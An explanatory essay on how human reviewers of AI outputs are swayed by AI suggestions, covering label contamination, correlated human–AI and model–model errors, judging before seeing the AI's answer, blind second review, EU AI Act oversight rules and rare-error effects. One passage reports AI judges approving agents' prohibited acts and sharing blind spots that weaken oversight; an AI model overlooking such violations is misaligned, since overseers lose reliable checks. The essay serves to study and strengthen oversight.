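Companies also use reviewers' answers as labels to test a model or train the next one. In Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's experiment, GPT-4 scored far better against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Five people labelled each quotation. A majority applied only 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without its suggestions, but between 81% and 87% when they could see them. The share that all five applied rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

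Agreement among annotators, which researchers often treat as a sign of good labels, rose here partly because everyone had seen the same suggestions. Beck and colleagues warn about this and cite earlier research in which errors were more systematic when people corrected a machine's labels than when they worked alone. A majority vote removes many random errors because different people make different ones, but it can't remove an error that most of them took from the same suggestion.

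The suggestions also changed what someone would conclude from the data, which were quotations from conversations about COVID-19 vaccination in New York. Unaided annotators found 4 quotations in which people said they had based their decision on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. People who saw suggestions took no less time than the others and failed about as many attention checks. Schroeder and colleagues think GPT-4 may have used some labels in a different sense from unaided people. GPT-4's F1 score for "Health Education & Support" was 0.20 against unaided labels and 0.76 against assisted ones, so people who saw its suggestions may have adopted its sense of the label.

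Training on such labels can teach a model to repeat its mistakes. In the worked example, 216 of the 387 items that the second reviewer confirms as defective are clean, and the AI had wrongly flagged all of them. If the company trains the next version on these labels, it treats those mistakes as correct answers. If reviewers check only flagged items, the 20 defects the AI missed also stay in the data labeled as clean. A test that uses labels made in the same way would score both kinds of error as correct. Neither Schroeder and colleagues nor Beck and colleagues retrained a model, so their experiments can't show how quickly such errors would build up.

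### The same mistakes without any contact

Hiding the AI's answer stops a reviewer from copying it, but the two can still make the same mistakes. A judgement made before seeing the answer is independent in the sense used so far, but it may not be statistically independent of the AI's, because the same feature can mislead both. For example, face recognition software and a witness who knows nothing about the search can both pick out the same innocent person because he looks like the culprit.

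Written answers have misleading features too. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that fluent language and citations can hide factual errors from people evaluating a language model's answers. If an AI judge also rewards fluency and citations, it will tend to approve the same wrong answers as a blind reviewer.

In the worked example, the AI wrongly flags 360 clean items and the independent reviewer wrongly marks 180. If their mistakes are unrelated, they are both wrong on 36. Now suppose that some items have a shadow that looks like a defect to both of them, so that their mistakes on clean items have a correlation of 0.25. The share of clean items that both get wrong is

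0.2 × 0.1 + 0.25 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.05

or 90 items. The reviewer now confirms 144 right flags and 90 wrong ones, so a confirmed item is defective 62% of the time instead of 80%. Overall, the reviewer still marks 80% of defective items and 10% of clean ones, so testing the reviewer alone would not reveal the problem.

I've no measured correlation for people and AI models to put in this formula.

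*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured the value of 0.25 in pairs of AI models. It is the correlation between the two models' errors when they judged the same claims without communicating. The paper also tested reading each model's judgement from its internal activity instead of its written answer. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the readings were more accurate than the written answers. The errors in the readings were at least as correlated, at 0.28.

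Better models may share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they are generally accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models improve. It found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which counts against one possible explanation, that good models fail only on hard questions with one tempting wrong answer.

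*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when two checkers share blind spots, the chance that both miss an error approaches the chance that a single checker misses it. That is true only if their errors are very strongly correlated. If each checker misses 20% of errors, both miss 4% when they are independent, 8% when the correlation is 0.25, and 20% when it is 1. At the correlation found for the two models, a second checker is still useful, but twice as many errors get past both checkers as the company would expect from multiplying the two rates.

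Blind agreement can't reveal errors that everyone shares. Suppose two reviewers are each wrong on 5% of checks and a judge on 2%, all independently. The reviewers will agree with each other about 90.5% of the time and with the judge about 93.2% of the time, very close to the blind results of Barres and colleagues. Now suppose all three also make the same mistake on a further 3% of checks. The agreement rates barely change, to 90.8% and 93.4%, but the judge's error rate rises from 2% to about 5%.

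A clear outside standard can help. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its day well, without giving them the list of checks. Four of the five objected to fewer than half of the runs that the benchmark's judge had failed. In 39% of the cases where they overlooked a failed check that human reviewers had rated as fair, they described the prohibited act in their explanations and approved of it. When given the checks, one of these models agreed with the benchmark's judge on 178 of 180 gradings. But the checks can't correct a mistake in the standard, and a person and an AI could still misread the same check.

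People can also supply a standard that a second model can't. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses human labels to test whether AI judges detect when a text claims more than its evidence supports. If another model supplied the labels, a judge with the same blind spot would be marked correct where both were wrong. This is a good reason to use people, provided they don't share the blind spot.

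### When a dependent reviewer is still worth having

A reviewer who follows the AI may still produce better results than one who works alone, so someone who cares only about the final decision could object that none of this matters. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which had people and a language model label texts by what they reveal about the speaker, gives some support for this objection. On items where the two had disagreed, the labels people originally applied were rarely wrong, but people often missed about half of the cases they should have marked, some of which the model had caught. These figures come only from disagreements, so people probably missed a smaller share of cases overall.

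Barres and colleagues found a larger benefit when people did the office work themselves. Twenty-one professionals met about 40% of the checks alone and about 60% with an AI assistant, but the best model working alone met 79% on the same tasks. The comparison favours the model because the people had little time and their assistant couldn't open spreadsheets. Still, if only the final result matters, a company also has to ask whether the person improves on the AI alone.

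In the worked example, the company can act on every flag, or only on those that one of the reviewers confirms:

| The company acts on | Clean items treated as defective | Flagged defects let through |
|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 360 | 0 |
| Flags confirmed by the reviewer who saw them | 216 | 9 |
| Flags confirmed by the independent reviewer | 36 | 36 |

The best choice depends on how much worse it is to let a defect through than to treat a clean item as defective. If letting a defect through is less than about 6.7 times as bad, the company should use the independent reviewer. If it is between 6.7 and 16 times as bad, the reviewer who saw the flags gives the best results. If it is more than 16 times as bad, the company should act on every flag.

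The reviewer who saw the flags can be the better choice because their disagreement is more reliable. Of the 153 flags they reject, only 9 are on defective items (6%), compared with 36 of the 360 flags the independent reviewer rejects (10%). Someone who usually goes along with the AI tends to object only when the evidence against it is strong.

To find out whether its own reviewers are like this, the company has to test them with the flags visible, on items whose true condition it knows. It can't find out from their rate of agreement, because a reviewer who confirmed 72% of the flags at random would agree just as often and add no information.

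## Does judging before seeing the AI's answer protect the reviewer?

A company can ask its reviewers to record their own answers before they see the AI's. The company then has an independent judgement of each item, and reviewers can still use the AI's help afterwards. Forensic scientists developed a similar procedure because their examiners often can't do the job without seeing something that might sway them.

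### From the evidence to the suspect

A fingerprint examiner compares a mark from the crime scene with a suspect's print. An examiner who sees the suspect's print first can mistake a smudge in the mark for a matching detail. After FBI examiners made a mistaken match in the Madrid bombing case, an official inquiry pointed to circular reasoning. According to *Biased and Biasing*, that finding was part of the reason the FBI laboratory put more emphasis on starting with the crime-scene evidence.

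A group of scientists proposed sequential unmasking for DNA evidence in 2008. Under this procedure, the examiner analyses and documents the crime scene evidence before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner may revise that analysis later but must document any changes. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) argues that this gives examiners too much freedom to revise, because documenting a biased change makes it easier to spot but doesn't prevent it.

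In their stricter version, linear sequential unmasking, examiners also record how confident they are in the first analysis, and the laboratory limits how they can change it. The laboratory might cap the number of changes, or let examiners add details but not delete them. It could also let them freely revise details they were unsure of, but forbid them to reverse a confident judgement or require a colleague's review first.

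Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka expanded the procedure in 2021 to cover expert decisions more generally. In the expanded form, experts start with the information that is most relevant, most objective and least likely to bias them. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a forensic pathologist, who should examine the body first. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025) describes a tool that helps laboratories apply the method to real cases. For a reviewer, it comes down to five steps:

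1. Remove information that has no bearing on the task.
2. Examine the evidence itself.
3. Record a judgement and how sure you are of it.
4. Look at the relevant information that could bias you.
5. Document any change and the reason for it.

An AI's answer is relevant because it is often right, but it can also bias the reviewer, so the reviewer should not see it until the fourth step. Stewart and Kukucka suggest this for face searches, where the software could hide its scores until the user has recorded a decision. They accept that users might still defer to the scores, but a sudden change of mind would at least be visible.

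### One suitcase video from start to finish

Suppose a reviewer checks the suitcase advertisement using software that hides the AI's findings and anything irrelevant to whether the product looks right, such as a note that the client has complained before. The reviewer watches the video and describes the suitcase, including the position of its wheels and logo. The software shows the catalogue photo only after that, so the photo can't influence what the reviewer first sees in the video.

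After comparing the two, the reviewer records "no defect" for the third scene with 60% confidence, and the software locks this answer. The software then shows the AI's finding that one wheel is in the wrong place. The reviewer looks again, sees that the wheel is halfway along the side but at the corner in the photo, and changes the answer to "defect". The file keeps both answers and the reviewer's reason: "Missed the wheel. It should be at the corner."

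If the reviewer had written "Can't see it, but the AI flagged it", the final answer would be the same, but a manager would know that it was based on the AI's flag. If the reviewer had been 95% sure of the original answer before changing it, the manager might ask a colleague to check the scene.

### What happens when people answer first

Public agencies often show the reviewer the AI's answer first. In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and an official then confirms or modifies the estimate. Officials disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Some officials may have reached the same view on their own, but nobody can tell how often, because they never record a judgement before seeing the estimate.

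In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) simulated such a system with 150 people from Spain. Participants read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed to guilt or all to innocence. They rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. An invented AI rated the first two defendants correctly and the third wrongly.

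One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group did the same but gave their own judgement first.

| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: own judgement correct in both cases | 35% | 63% |
| AI wrong: own judgement correct | 66% | 37% |
| AI wrong: answer correct with the AI's rating on screen | 43% | 34% |

The first two rows compare people who had not yet seen the AI's rating with people who had, so they mainly show that the rating influenced judgements, for better and for worse. The last row is a fairer test of whether judging first helps, because by then everyone had seen the wrong rating. Those who had judged first still did better by 9 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with judging first having any effect from a loss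 of about 6 points to a gain of about 25.

Among the 74 people who judged first, the number with the right answer fell from 49 to 32 after they saw the AI's wrong rating. Only 10 of them adopted that rating, while 32 chose "medium". In the other group, 15 adopted it and 35 chose "medium". The people who chose "medium" seem to have compromised between the statements and the AI. A company that counts only the reviewers who copy an AI's mistakes would miss this influence.

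A second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases, clearer statements and a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who hadn't yet seen its rating put the probability of guilt at 18 on average, and people who had seen it put it at 28. Both averages are well below the midpoint, so clear evidence probably limits how much a wrong AI answer can sway people.

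Earlier experiments give more support to judging first. In a 2021 experiment described by Agudo and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered before seeing its suggestion followed it less and did better than those who saw it first. Both groups still showed some automation bias. In an experiment by Green and Chen, people made predictions about defendants awaiting trial, and those who made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate.

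More recent experiments show that people still defer to the AI after giving their own answer. In the 2025 face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, everyone answered before seeing the system's verdict, and its mistakes made them less accurate. In the 2026 office benchmark by Barres and colleagues, reviewers dropped most of their shared objections once they saw the AI judge's rulings. Neither study had a group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show whether answering first reduced the damage.

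Even a reviewer's first answers may not stay independent of the AI for long. People who see repeated "match" verdicts can begin to expect them, as in the study by Mueller and colleagues, so a reviewer's first answer on the two-hundredth item may depend partly on the AI's verdicts on earlier items.

Results from one AI may also not apply to another. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) uses mathematical models to show how an experiment's design could change how much people follow an algorithm. In one model, people follow it less after seeing it make mistakes. The AI in both experiments by Agudo and colleagues was wrong a third of the time. Reviewers might defer more to an AI that they rarely catch in a mistake.

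### Revise, stand by or call it ambiguous

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) used a similar procedure to check an AI's labels. For 552 pairs of a patient and a clinical trial, the researchers asked GPT-5 whether the patient was eligible, using five differently worded prompts, and took the majority verdict. One clinician then judged 32 of the pairs without seeing GPT-5's verdicts and reached a different verdict on 15.

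For each disagreement, the clinician next saw both verdicts, the reasoning behind all five of GPT-5's answers, and one to three explanations from other AI systems that had reached the same verdict as GPT-5. The clinician then had to revise the original verdict, stand by it or call the case ambiguous, and give a one-line reason. The clinician revised 4 verdicts, stood by 1 and called 10 cases ambiguous.

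The clinician initially agreed with the AI in 17 of 32 cases, or 53%. After the second look, agreement was 97% if the ten ambiguous cases count as agreement and 81% if they count as half. Counting them as disagreement would give 66%, but the researchers don't report that figure because the clinician had accepted the AI's reading as defensible each time. That is a fair reason, but the clinician had initially disagreed with the AI in all ten cases.

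The procedure could also raise agreement but not lower it, because the clinician reopened only the 15 verdicts that differed from the AI's and saw arguments only for the AI's side. Any mistakes they shared in the 17 matching verdicts stayed hidden. A fairer design would reopen some of the agreements too and include the best case for the clinician's original verdict. Because only one clinician took part, we can't tell how often another would have changed their verdicts. The researchers say that this was not a blind second review. They also deliberately chose many difficult pairs, so agreement on ordinary pairs is probably higher than 53%.

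The first verdicts were still useful, because they exposed a disagreement about how to treat patients whose records didn't mention a fact that the trial required. A strict reader would call these patients ineligible, whereas the AI left the question for an in-person visit. The clinician wrote of one case that it was "acceptable if listed as a to-do at the screening visit". The trial's organisers can decide which rule to apply, but they might never have noticed the question if the clinician had read the AI's reasoning first.

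### What survives if the reviewer adopts the AI's answer?

Judging first can reduce the AI's influence on the first judgement, leave a record of its later influence, and show how accurate the reviewer is alone. But if the reviewer then always adopts the AI's answer, the final decisions are the same as the AI's. The benefits are then only in the first answers, so the company has to keep those answers and use them.

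In the earlier worked example, the independent reviewer agrees with 180 of the AI's 540 flags. Suppose this reviewer then sees the flags and confirms all of them. A manager learns nothing from the final answers, because only a third of the confirmed flags are right, the same share as before the review. But the manager can use the reviewer's first answers to separate 180 flags that are 80% likely to be right from 360 that are only 10% likely to be.

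If the company later learns the right answers, it can also check whether the reviewer's changes help. Suppose two reviewers each get 80 of 100 items right alone and 85 after seeing the AI's answers. The first corrects 5 mistakes and keeps every right answer, while the second corrects 12 mistakes but changes 7 right answers to wrong ones. The second reviewer has more trouble telling when the AI is wrong, but the company can see this only by comparing each reviewer's answers from before and after seeing the AI's.

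All of this depends on reviewers making an effort the first time. Someone who expects to adopt the AI's answer has little reason to study the video, and may type anything to reach the next screen. That first answer would look independent but provide almost no information about the item, and it would make the reviewer seem less accurate than they are. The company could give reviewers a reason to try by grading their first answers, or by sometimes treating the first answer as final and never showing them the AI's.

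### A video can be watched again

The argument for testing a witness's memory of a suspect only once is that the test changes the memory. Watching a video doesn't change it, so a company that discovers its reviewers relied on a faulty AI can give the same items to people who have never seen the AI's answers. The original reviewers are less suitable because they may remember those answers, as the person who reviewed Anoki's ads twice may have.

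An AI's influence on a reviewer is therefore usually easier to correct than an officer's influence on a witness. This weakens the case for requiring reviewers to judge every item before seeing the AI's answer. A company could instead show the AI's answers routinely and have new people review a sample without them, as long as it keeps the exact version of each item that the first reviewer saw.

Some evidence can't be kept so easily. A web page that an AI agent relied on may change by the next day, and a caseworker can't have the same first conversation with a parent twice. A police officer checking an AI-drafted report against their own memory is much like a witness. In these cases, it makes sense to protect the first judgement as carefully as police should protect a witness's. A fresh review may also come too late, for example if an agency has already stopped someone's welfare payments.

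### What answering first costs

The most obvious drawback of judging first is that it takes longer. In the Stanford team's court trial, the AI saved the law students time partly because they didn't have to search the file. A student who had to answer first would still do the whole search, then spend more time on the AI's answer. Court staff have only a few minutes per case, so they probably couldn't do this every time.

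A company could ask reviewers to answer before seeing the AI's answer on a random tenth of the items. This would measure the reviewers' own accuracy with a tenth of the extra work, but it wouldn't protect their judgement on the rest. It might also mislead the company about how often reviewers defer to the AI. In another model that Raji and Liu describe, people become more likely to follow an algorithm as they see its recommendations on a larger share of cases. If a trial shows the AI's answers on only half of the items, reviewers might rely on them less than they would in daily use.

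Reviewers who work alone first also lose the AI's help in knowing where to look. They get it back when they see the AI's finding, but only if they are willing to examine the scene again. A possible compromise is to point out the evidence before the reviewer's first answer and reveal the AI's conclusion afterwards. Jain and colleagues similarly showed raters search results and quotations without the AI's verdict, which helped at first but not in a later round. However, pointing at a single wheel already suggests that something is wrong with it.

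People can also become attached to a first answer. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, participants who were sure of their first answer rarely switched to the system's, whether it was right or wrong, so they avoided some of its mistakes but also failed to correct some of their own. Limits on changes, like those that Dror and colleagues propose, would make this worse. Forbidding changes to confident answers makes little sense when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, as it often is. Asking reviewers to give a reason for a change, and to get a colleague's view if they had been very confident, would lose less of the AI's help.

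### Does the order matter if people see everything in the end?

In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) tested whether delaying biasing information is enough to prevent bias. They asked 308 people, most with no experience of the task, to assess the risk that a fictional man imprisoned for rape would reoffend. Participants used a standard risk scale, which is based on facts such as age and previous convictions, and learned that the correct result was below-average risk. They then said whether their own assessment was higher than the scale's, lower or the same.

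Some participants also read details that the scale doesn't use, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim. Of those who never saw these details, 48% departed from the scale's result, compared with 76% of those who saw them before using the scale and 72% of those who saw them afterwards. Nearly all departures were upward. The researchers calculated that the data were about 7.5 times as likely if delaying the details had no benefit as if it had one. When they left out the quarter of participants who had used the scale incorrectly, that ratio fell to 2.75, which is weak evidence.

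Kukucka, who helped devise the expanded procedure, and Adele Quigley-McBride criticised the experiment. They pointed out that the procedure tells experts to leave out irrelevant information altogether rather than read it later. They also objected that real experts don't learn the correct score, and that the experiment couldn't show how people's assessments changed as they read more.

In their reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere say leaving the details out is often unrealistic. Psychologists who assess offenders have little guidance on what counts as relevant, and German law requires them to consider the individual case. Oberlader and Verschuere defend giving everyone the correct score as a way to start them all from the same point. They accept that the experiment couldn't track changes of mind, and that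 researchers still need to test the rest of the procedure, preferably with experts.

The objection about irrelevant details describes the procedure correctly, but it does little to reassure a company using AI, because the reviewer has to see the AI's answer at some point to benefit from it. The lack of information about changes of mind is a more important gap. People in the delayed group used the scale before they read the details, but they didn't record their own view of the man's risk until afterwards. The experiment therefore tested a delay without the first judgement that the full procedure requires. Agudo and colleagues did ask for that judgement, and a third of the people who got it right alone no longer had the right answer after seeing the AI's.

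## Do blind second reviews, planted errors and warnings work for AI review?

If a reviewer abandons a correct first answer after seeing the AI's, a second reviewer can still catch the mistake. But a second reviewer who reads "AI: defect found, confirmed by reviewer" before watching the video has two suggestions to resist.

### A second reader who hasn't seen the first answer

*Face Matching Lineups* (Yuen, 2024) describes the procedure that the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which the FBI set up in 2009, recommends for comparing a suspect's face with a video image. One forensic examiner compares the faces and forms an opinion, then another repeats all the work without knowing that opinion. In a blind review of AI output, the second reviewer similarly sees neither the AI's finding nor the first reviewer's answer.

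The best evidence for blind second reviews is indirect. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, a label shifted people's answers about as much whether they thought it came from a person or a computer. A second reviewer who sees a colleague's "yes" is in much the same position as those volunteers.

The earlier worked example gives an idea of how much a blind second review could help. The AI flagged 180 defective items and 360 clean ones, and a reviewer who saw the flags confirmed 171 of the defective items and 216 of the clean ones. Suppose the company sends these 387 items to another person. A blind reader marks 80% of the defective items and 10% of the clean ones as defective, as before. We assume, using invented rates, that a reader who sees both earlier answers agrees with them on 97% of the defective items and 80% of the clean ones.

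| Second reader | Defective items confirmed | Clean items confirmed | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 171 | 216 | 44% |
| Sees both earlier answers | 166 | 173 | 49% |
| Blind | 137 | 22 | 86% |

The figures for the blind reader are based on the assumption that their mistakes are independent of everyone else's. The gain is smaller when reviewers tend to make the same mistake, such as taking a shadow for a defect.

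Blind review is expensive because the second reader repeats the whole job. In this case, the second reader also disagrees with the first on 228 of the 387 items, including 34 real defects, and somebody has to settle those disagreements. A company that can't afford this could send only a random sample for blind review, which would measure the problem but leave most of it unfixed.

A blind review can also fail because of how the company picks items. If only flagged items reach the second reader, the reader knows the AI flagged them all, even with the flags hidden. Yuen makes a similar point about faces. An examiner who doesn't know a colleague's opinion may still assume that the one suspect on the screen is probably the culprit. Mixing in items that the AI didn't flag would fix this, but the second reader would have more items to review.

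### Does European law require blind review?

The European Union's AI Act contains a two-person rule. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which covers human oversight of AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent and trained people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This rule does not apply to police, border, migration or asylum uses if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. These are among the uses where a false match can do the most damage.

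None of this applies yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on the group of high-risk systems that includes remote biometric identification. The rules for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed both dates partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

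"Separately" doesn't clearly mean "blind". *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the system's own operator to be one of the two people. It adds that automatic system logs of their separate checks could be enough. Article 12, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the logs to identify the people who checked the match. Neither provision requires the company to hide one person's verdict from the other.

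Two employees could therefore look at a match one after the other, the second seeing the first's approval, and the log would contain two names. A court might decide that this isn't separate verification, since otherwise the word "separate" would exclude nothing. But even under a strict reading, both people would know what the software concluded, because they are verifying its match. A future standard could at least require each of them to record a verdict before seeing the other's.

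The duty to enable awareness of automation bias is even weaker. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that awareness is a state of mind, so regulators would probably have to look for the bias itself as evidence that a company had failed to make reviewers aware of it. One bad decision rarely proves bias, because a reviewer who approved a wrong match may have relied too much on the software or may have looked carefully and still made a mistake. In some cases, such as whether a hiring decision was fair, people don't agree on the right answer.

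Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might check the timestamps of decisions for signs of inattention. They also worry that companies selling AI will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. The Act places the duty on those companies, but the organisation using the system controls the reviewers' workload and much of their training. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the organisation should share the responsibility.

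A regulator could test whether human oversight works instead of asking what reviewers were aware of. This seems a better approach because a regulator can count the mistakes that reviewers catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. Green would go further for public agencies and make them publish evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before they adopt it.

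### Adding answers known to be wrong

In a face search, every person on the candidate list is a possible suspect, so no choice is obviously a mistake. Every pick in Stewart and Kukucka's simulated searches was an error, but police looking at the same choices would not know that. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding fillers to the list, such as similar-looking people who died before the crime.

In 2018, Adele Quigley-McBride and Gary Wells tested the use of fillers in fingerprint comparison. According to Yuen, adding fillers reduced false matches to the suspect's print, and slightly reduced correct matches, compared with showing the suspect's print alone. Mistaken matches landed on fillers instead, where they did no harm, but people did not become better at saying that nothing matched.

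Yuen then tested the idea on faces. 541 students compared stills from staged crime videos with police-style photographs, seeing one photograph in half of the comparisons and six in the rest. Yuen had to estimate how often an innocent suspect would have been picked, because the target-absent lineups had no designated one. One estimate divided the wrong picks equally among the six faces, and the other divided them among only the faces that looked plausible enough to attract picks.

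| | One face | Six faces |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit present: student picks the culprit | 83% | 65% |
| Culprit absent: student picks anyone | 20% | 59% |
| Culprit absent: innocent suspect picked, if all six faces are equally likely | 20% | 10% |
| Culprit absent: innocent suspect picked, if the suspect is one of the plausible faces | 20% | 23% |
| Identified suspects who are guilty | 82% | 85% or 74% |

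With a fair lineup, 85% of the suspects identified would be guilty, slightly more than with one face. Researchers had built these lineups to be fair, but on average only about three of the six faces were plausible. If the innocent suspect is one of those three, the figure drops to 74%, and comparing one face at a time works better. A face search picks suspects because they resemble the culprit, so 74% is probably closer to what police would get.

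Fillers didn't improve sensitivity under either estimate. Converting the table's percentages gives a d′ of about 1.8 for one face and 1.7 for six equally plausible faces, while the criterion rises from about −0.1 to 0.4. With the other estimate, d′ falls to about 1.1. The conversion is rough because a lineup has more than two outcomes, but in Yuen's own analysis, students also distinguished guilty suspects from innocent ones better with a single face. Fillers mainly help by making some errors visible.

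A reviewer of AI answers could get a lineup too. In the court trial, the AI might report that a debtor last paid on 4 December 2022. Instead of asking the student to confirm that date, the software could mix it with five dates from the same file that are known to be wrong, and ask which, if any, is the last payment. The student would not know which date the AI had chosen, and picking one of the other five would show that the student was guessing.

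A lineup, which shows the reviewer the AI's answer among believable wrong ones, would work best for short answers such as dates, amounts and names. Somebody has to find the wrong answers and be certain that they are wrong, and the reviewer has more to read. If five of the dates are obviously from another decade, the lineup only looks like a safeguard. For a long report or a computer program, writing five plausible alternatives could take more work than the review.

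### What hiding a good score throws away

The most cautious design that Stewart and Kukucka discuss hides the software's scores from the user and shuffles the candidate list. The user then has to judge the faces without knowing which one the software scored highest.

If the software is good, this wastes information. Suppose a reviewer alone has a d′ of 1.5 and the software has a d′ of 2. If their errors are unrelated and someone combines their evidence perfectly, the resulting sensitivity is

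√(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5

With equal numbers of true and false matches, and no bias towards either answer, accuracy is about 77% for the reviewer, 84% for the software and 89% for the best combination of the two. A company that hides the score and keeps only the reviewer's answer is 12 percentage points less accurate than that combination, and less accurate than the software alone.

Shuffling also wastes the reviewer's time. Suppose the reviewer can properly study only ten of 50 candidates. If the software puts the right person in its top ten 90% of the time, a ranked list gives the reviewer a good chance of finding him. Shuffling the list reduces the chance that he is among the first ten to 20%.

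The fingerprint experiments by Dror and Wertheim gave mixed evidence of this drawback. The examiners also believed they were seeing ordinary ranked lists, and may have neglected the lower positions for that reason. People who know the order is random might spread their attention more evenly.

A company can use a score without showing it to the reviewer. The software could choose the ten strongest candidates, shuffle them, and combine its scores with the reviewer's recorded answers afterwards. The reviewer wouldn't see the scores but would still get most of the benefit of the search. This would work only if the company knew how accurate both the reviewer and the software were. It would also leave the final decision to a formula, which some laws may not allow.

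### Telling people that the answer may be wrong

The usual lineup warning, that the culprit may not be present, mostly makes witnesses less willing to pick anyone, so it protects some innocent suspects but also prevents some correct identifications.

If reviewers take seriously a warning that the AI may be wrong, they need more evidence before confirming a defect it reports, but less before reporting one it missed. This brings their criteria for the two cases closer together, so their decisions depend less on the AI.

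In face-matching experiments by Fysh and Bindemann, some students knew that some of the labels were wrong and tried to ignore them. The labels shifted these students' criterion less than half as much as they did for students told to check each pair carefully. The two groups took part in separate experiments, so something other than the warning may explain the difference.

A warning could make the final decisions worse if it persuaded reviewers to ignore the AI completely. The invented reviewer at the start would then contradict more of the AI's mistakes, but their accuracy would fall from about 79% to 69%. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly warn that efforts to prevent automation bias could make people discount useful outputs.

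General warnings probably do little for sensitivity because they don't indicate which answer is wrong. The programmers who supervised a coding agent missed most of the silent defects in the first round, even though their instructions explained the limits of the automatic checks. A specific warning, such as "This model often confuses the invoice date with the payment date," might do more because it gives the reviewer something to look for, much as training does. It could also make the reviewer overlook other kinds of mistakes, so the company would need to keep the list of known faults up to date.

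### Showing one candidate at a time

Stewart and Kukucka also suggest showing the faces from a search one at a time to discourage people from choosing whichever looks most like the picture. Lineup research supports this only weakly, since the method may mainly make witnesses more cautious.

A long candidate list has a further problem. In Yuen's experiment, students wrongly accepted an innocent person in 20% of comparisons with a single face. If someone made six such comparisons in a row, and each decision was independent, the chance of accepting at least one innocent person would be

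1 − 0.8⁶ = 74%

That is higher than the 59% of students who picked somebody when they saw six faces together. The decisions wouldn't be fully independent, since a cautious person would be cautious each time. But a separate yes or no for each face gives people more chances to make a mistake, and real searches can return dozens of faces. Anyone using this method would have to require more evidence as the list gets longer.

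For AI answers, the equivalent is to review each claim in a report separately instead of approving the report as a whole. This could keep reviewers from accepting a weak claim because the summary around it is fluent. But it could also make them miss a contradiction between two claims that each look fine alone.

### Why rare errors are easy to miss

A witness usually makes one decision about a suspect, but a reviewer may make hundreds of decisions a day. If the AI is good, "approve" is nearly always the right answer, which changes how people look for errors.

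In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search simulated baggage scans for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the scans contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Follow-up experiments published in 2007 traced the extra misses to a higher criterion, not to lower sensitivity. The volunteers could still tell scans with tools from scans without them about as well, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a tool when tools were rare.

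This is partly reasonable. If p is the share of AI outputs that are wrong, and a reviewer just wants to make as few mistakes as possible, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) ÷ p] ÷ d′

For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, this gives:

| AI outputs that are wrong | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

When only 1% of outputs are wrong, a skilled reviewer who is trying to be accurate could miss 90% of the errors and still be right 99% of the time, the same as someone who approves everything. If missing an error is 20 times as bad as rejecting a correct output, the reviewer should be far more suspicious, and would then catch 58% of errors and reject 3.6% of correct outputs.

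Fatigue makes this harder. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue" among people who have to approve one AI agent action after another. They argue that supervising these systems wears down the skills it requires. Their remedies include breaks, moving people between tasks, and having reviewers regularly do the work without AI. Breaks may restore attention, but a rested reviewer who hasn't seen an error all week still has good reason to expect the next output to be right.

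### False weapons in real bags

Because real weapons are rare in baggage, airports use software that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray scans of real bags, a method called threat image projection. The screener soon learns whether they spotted the picture, and the airport gets a record of how often each screener spots the inserted pictures.

Wolfe's later experiments support part of this approach. Volunteers became less reluctant to report rare targets after short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback, and the improvement lasted through stretches with few targets and no feedback. Several other methods failed. However, the experiments took place in a laboratory, and bursts of practice differ from inserting a false gun every hour or so.

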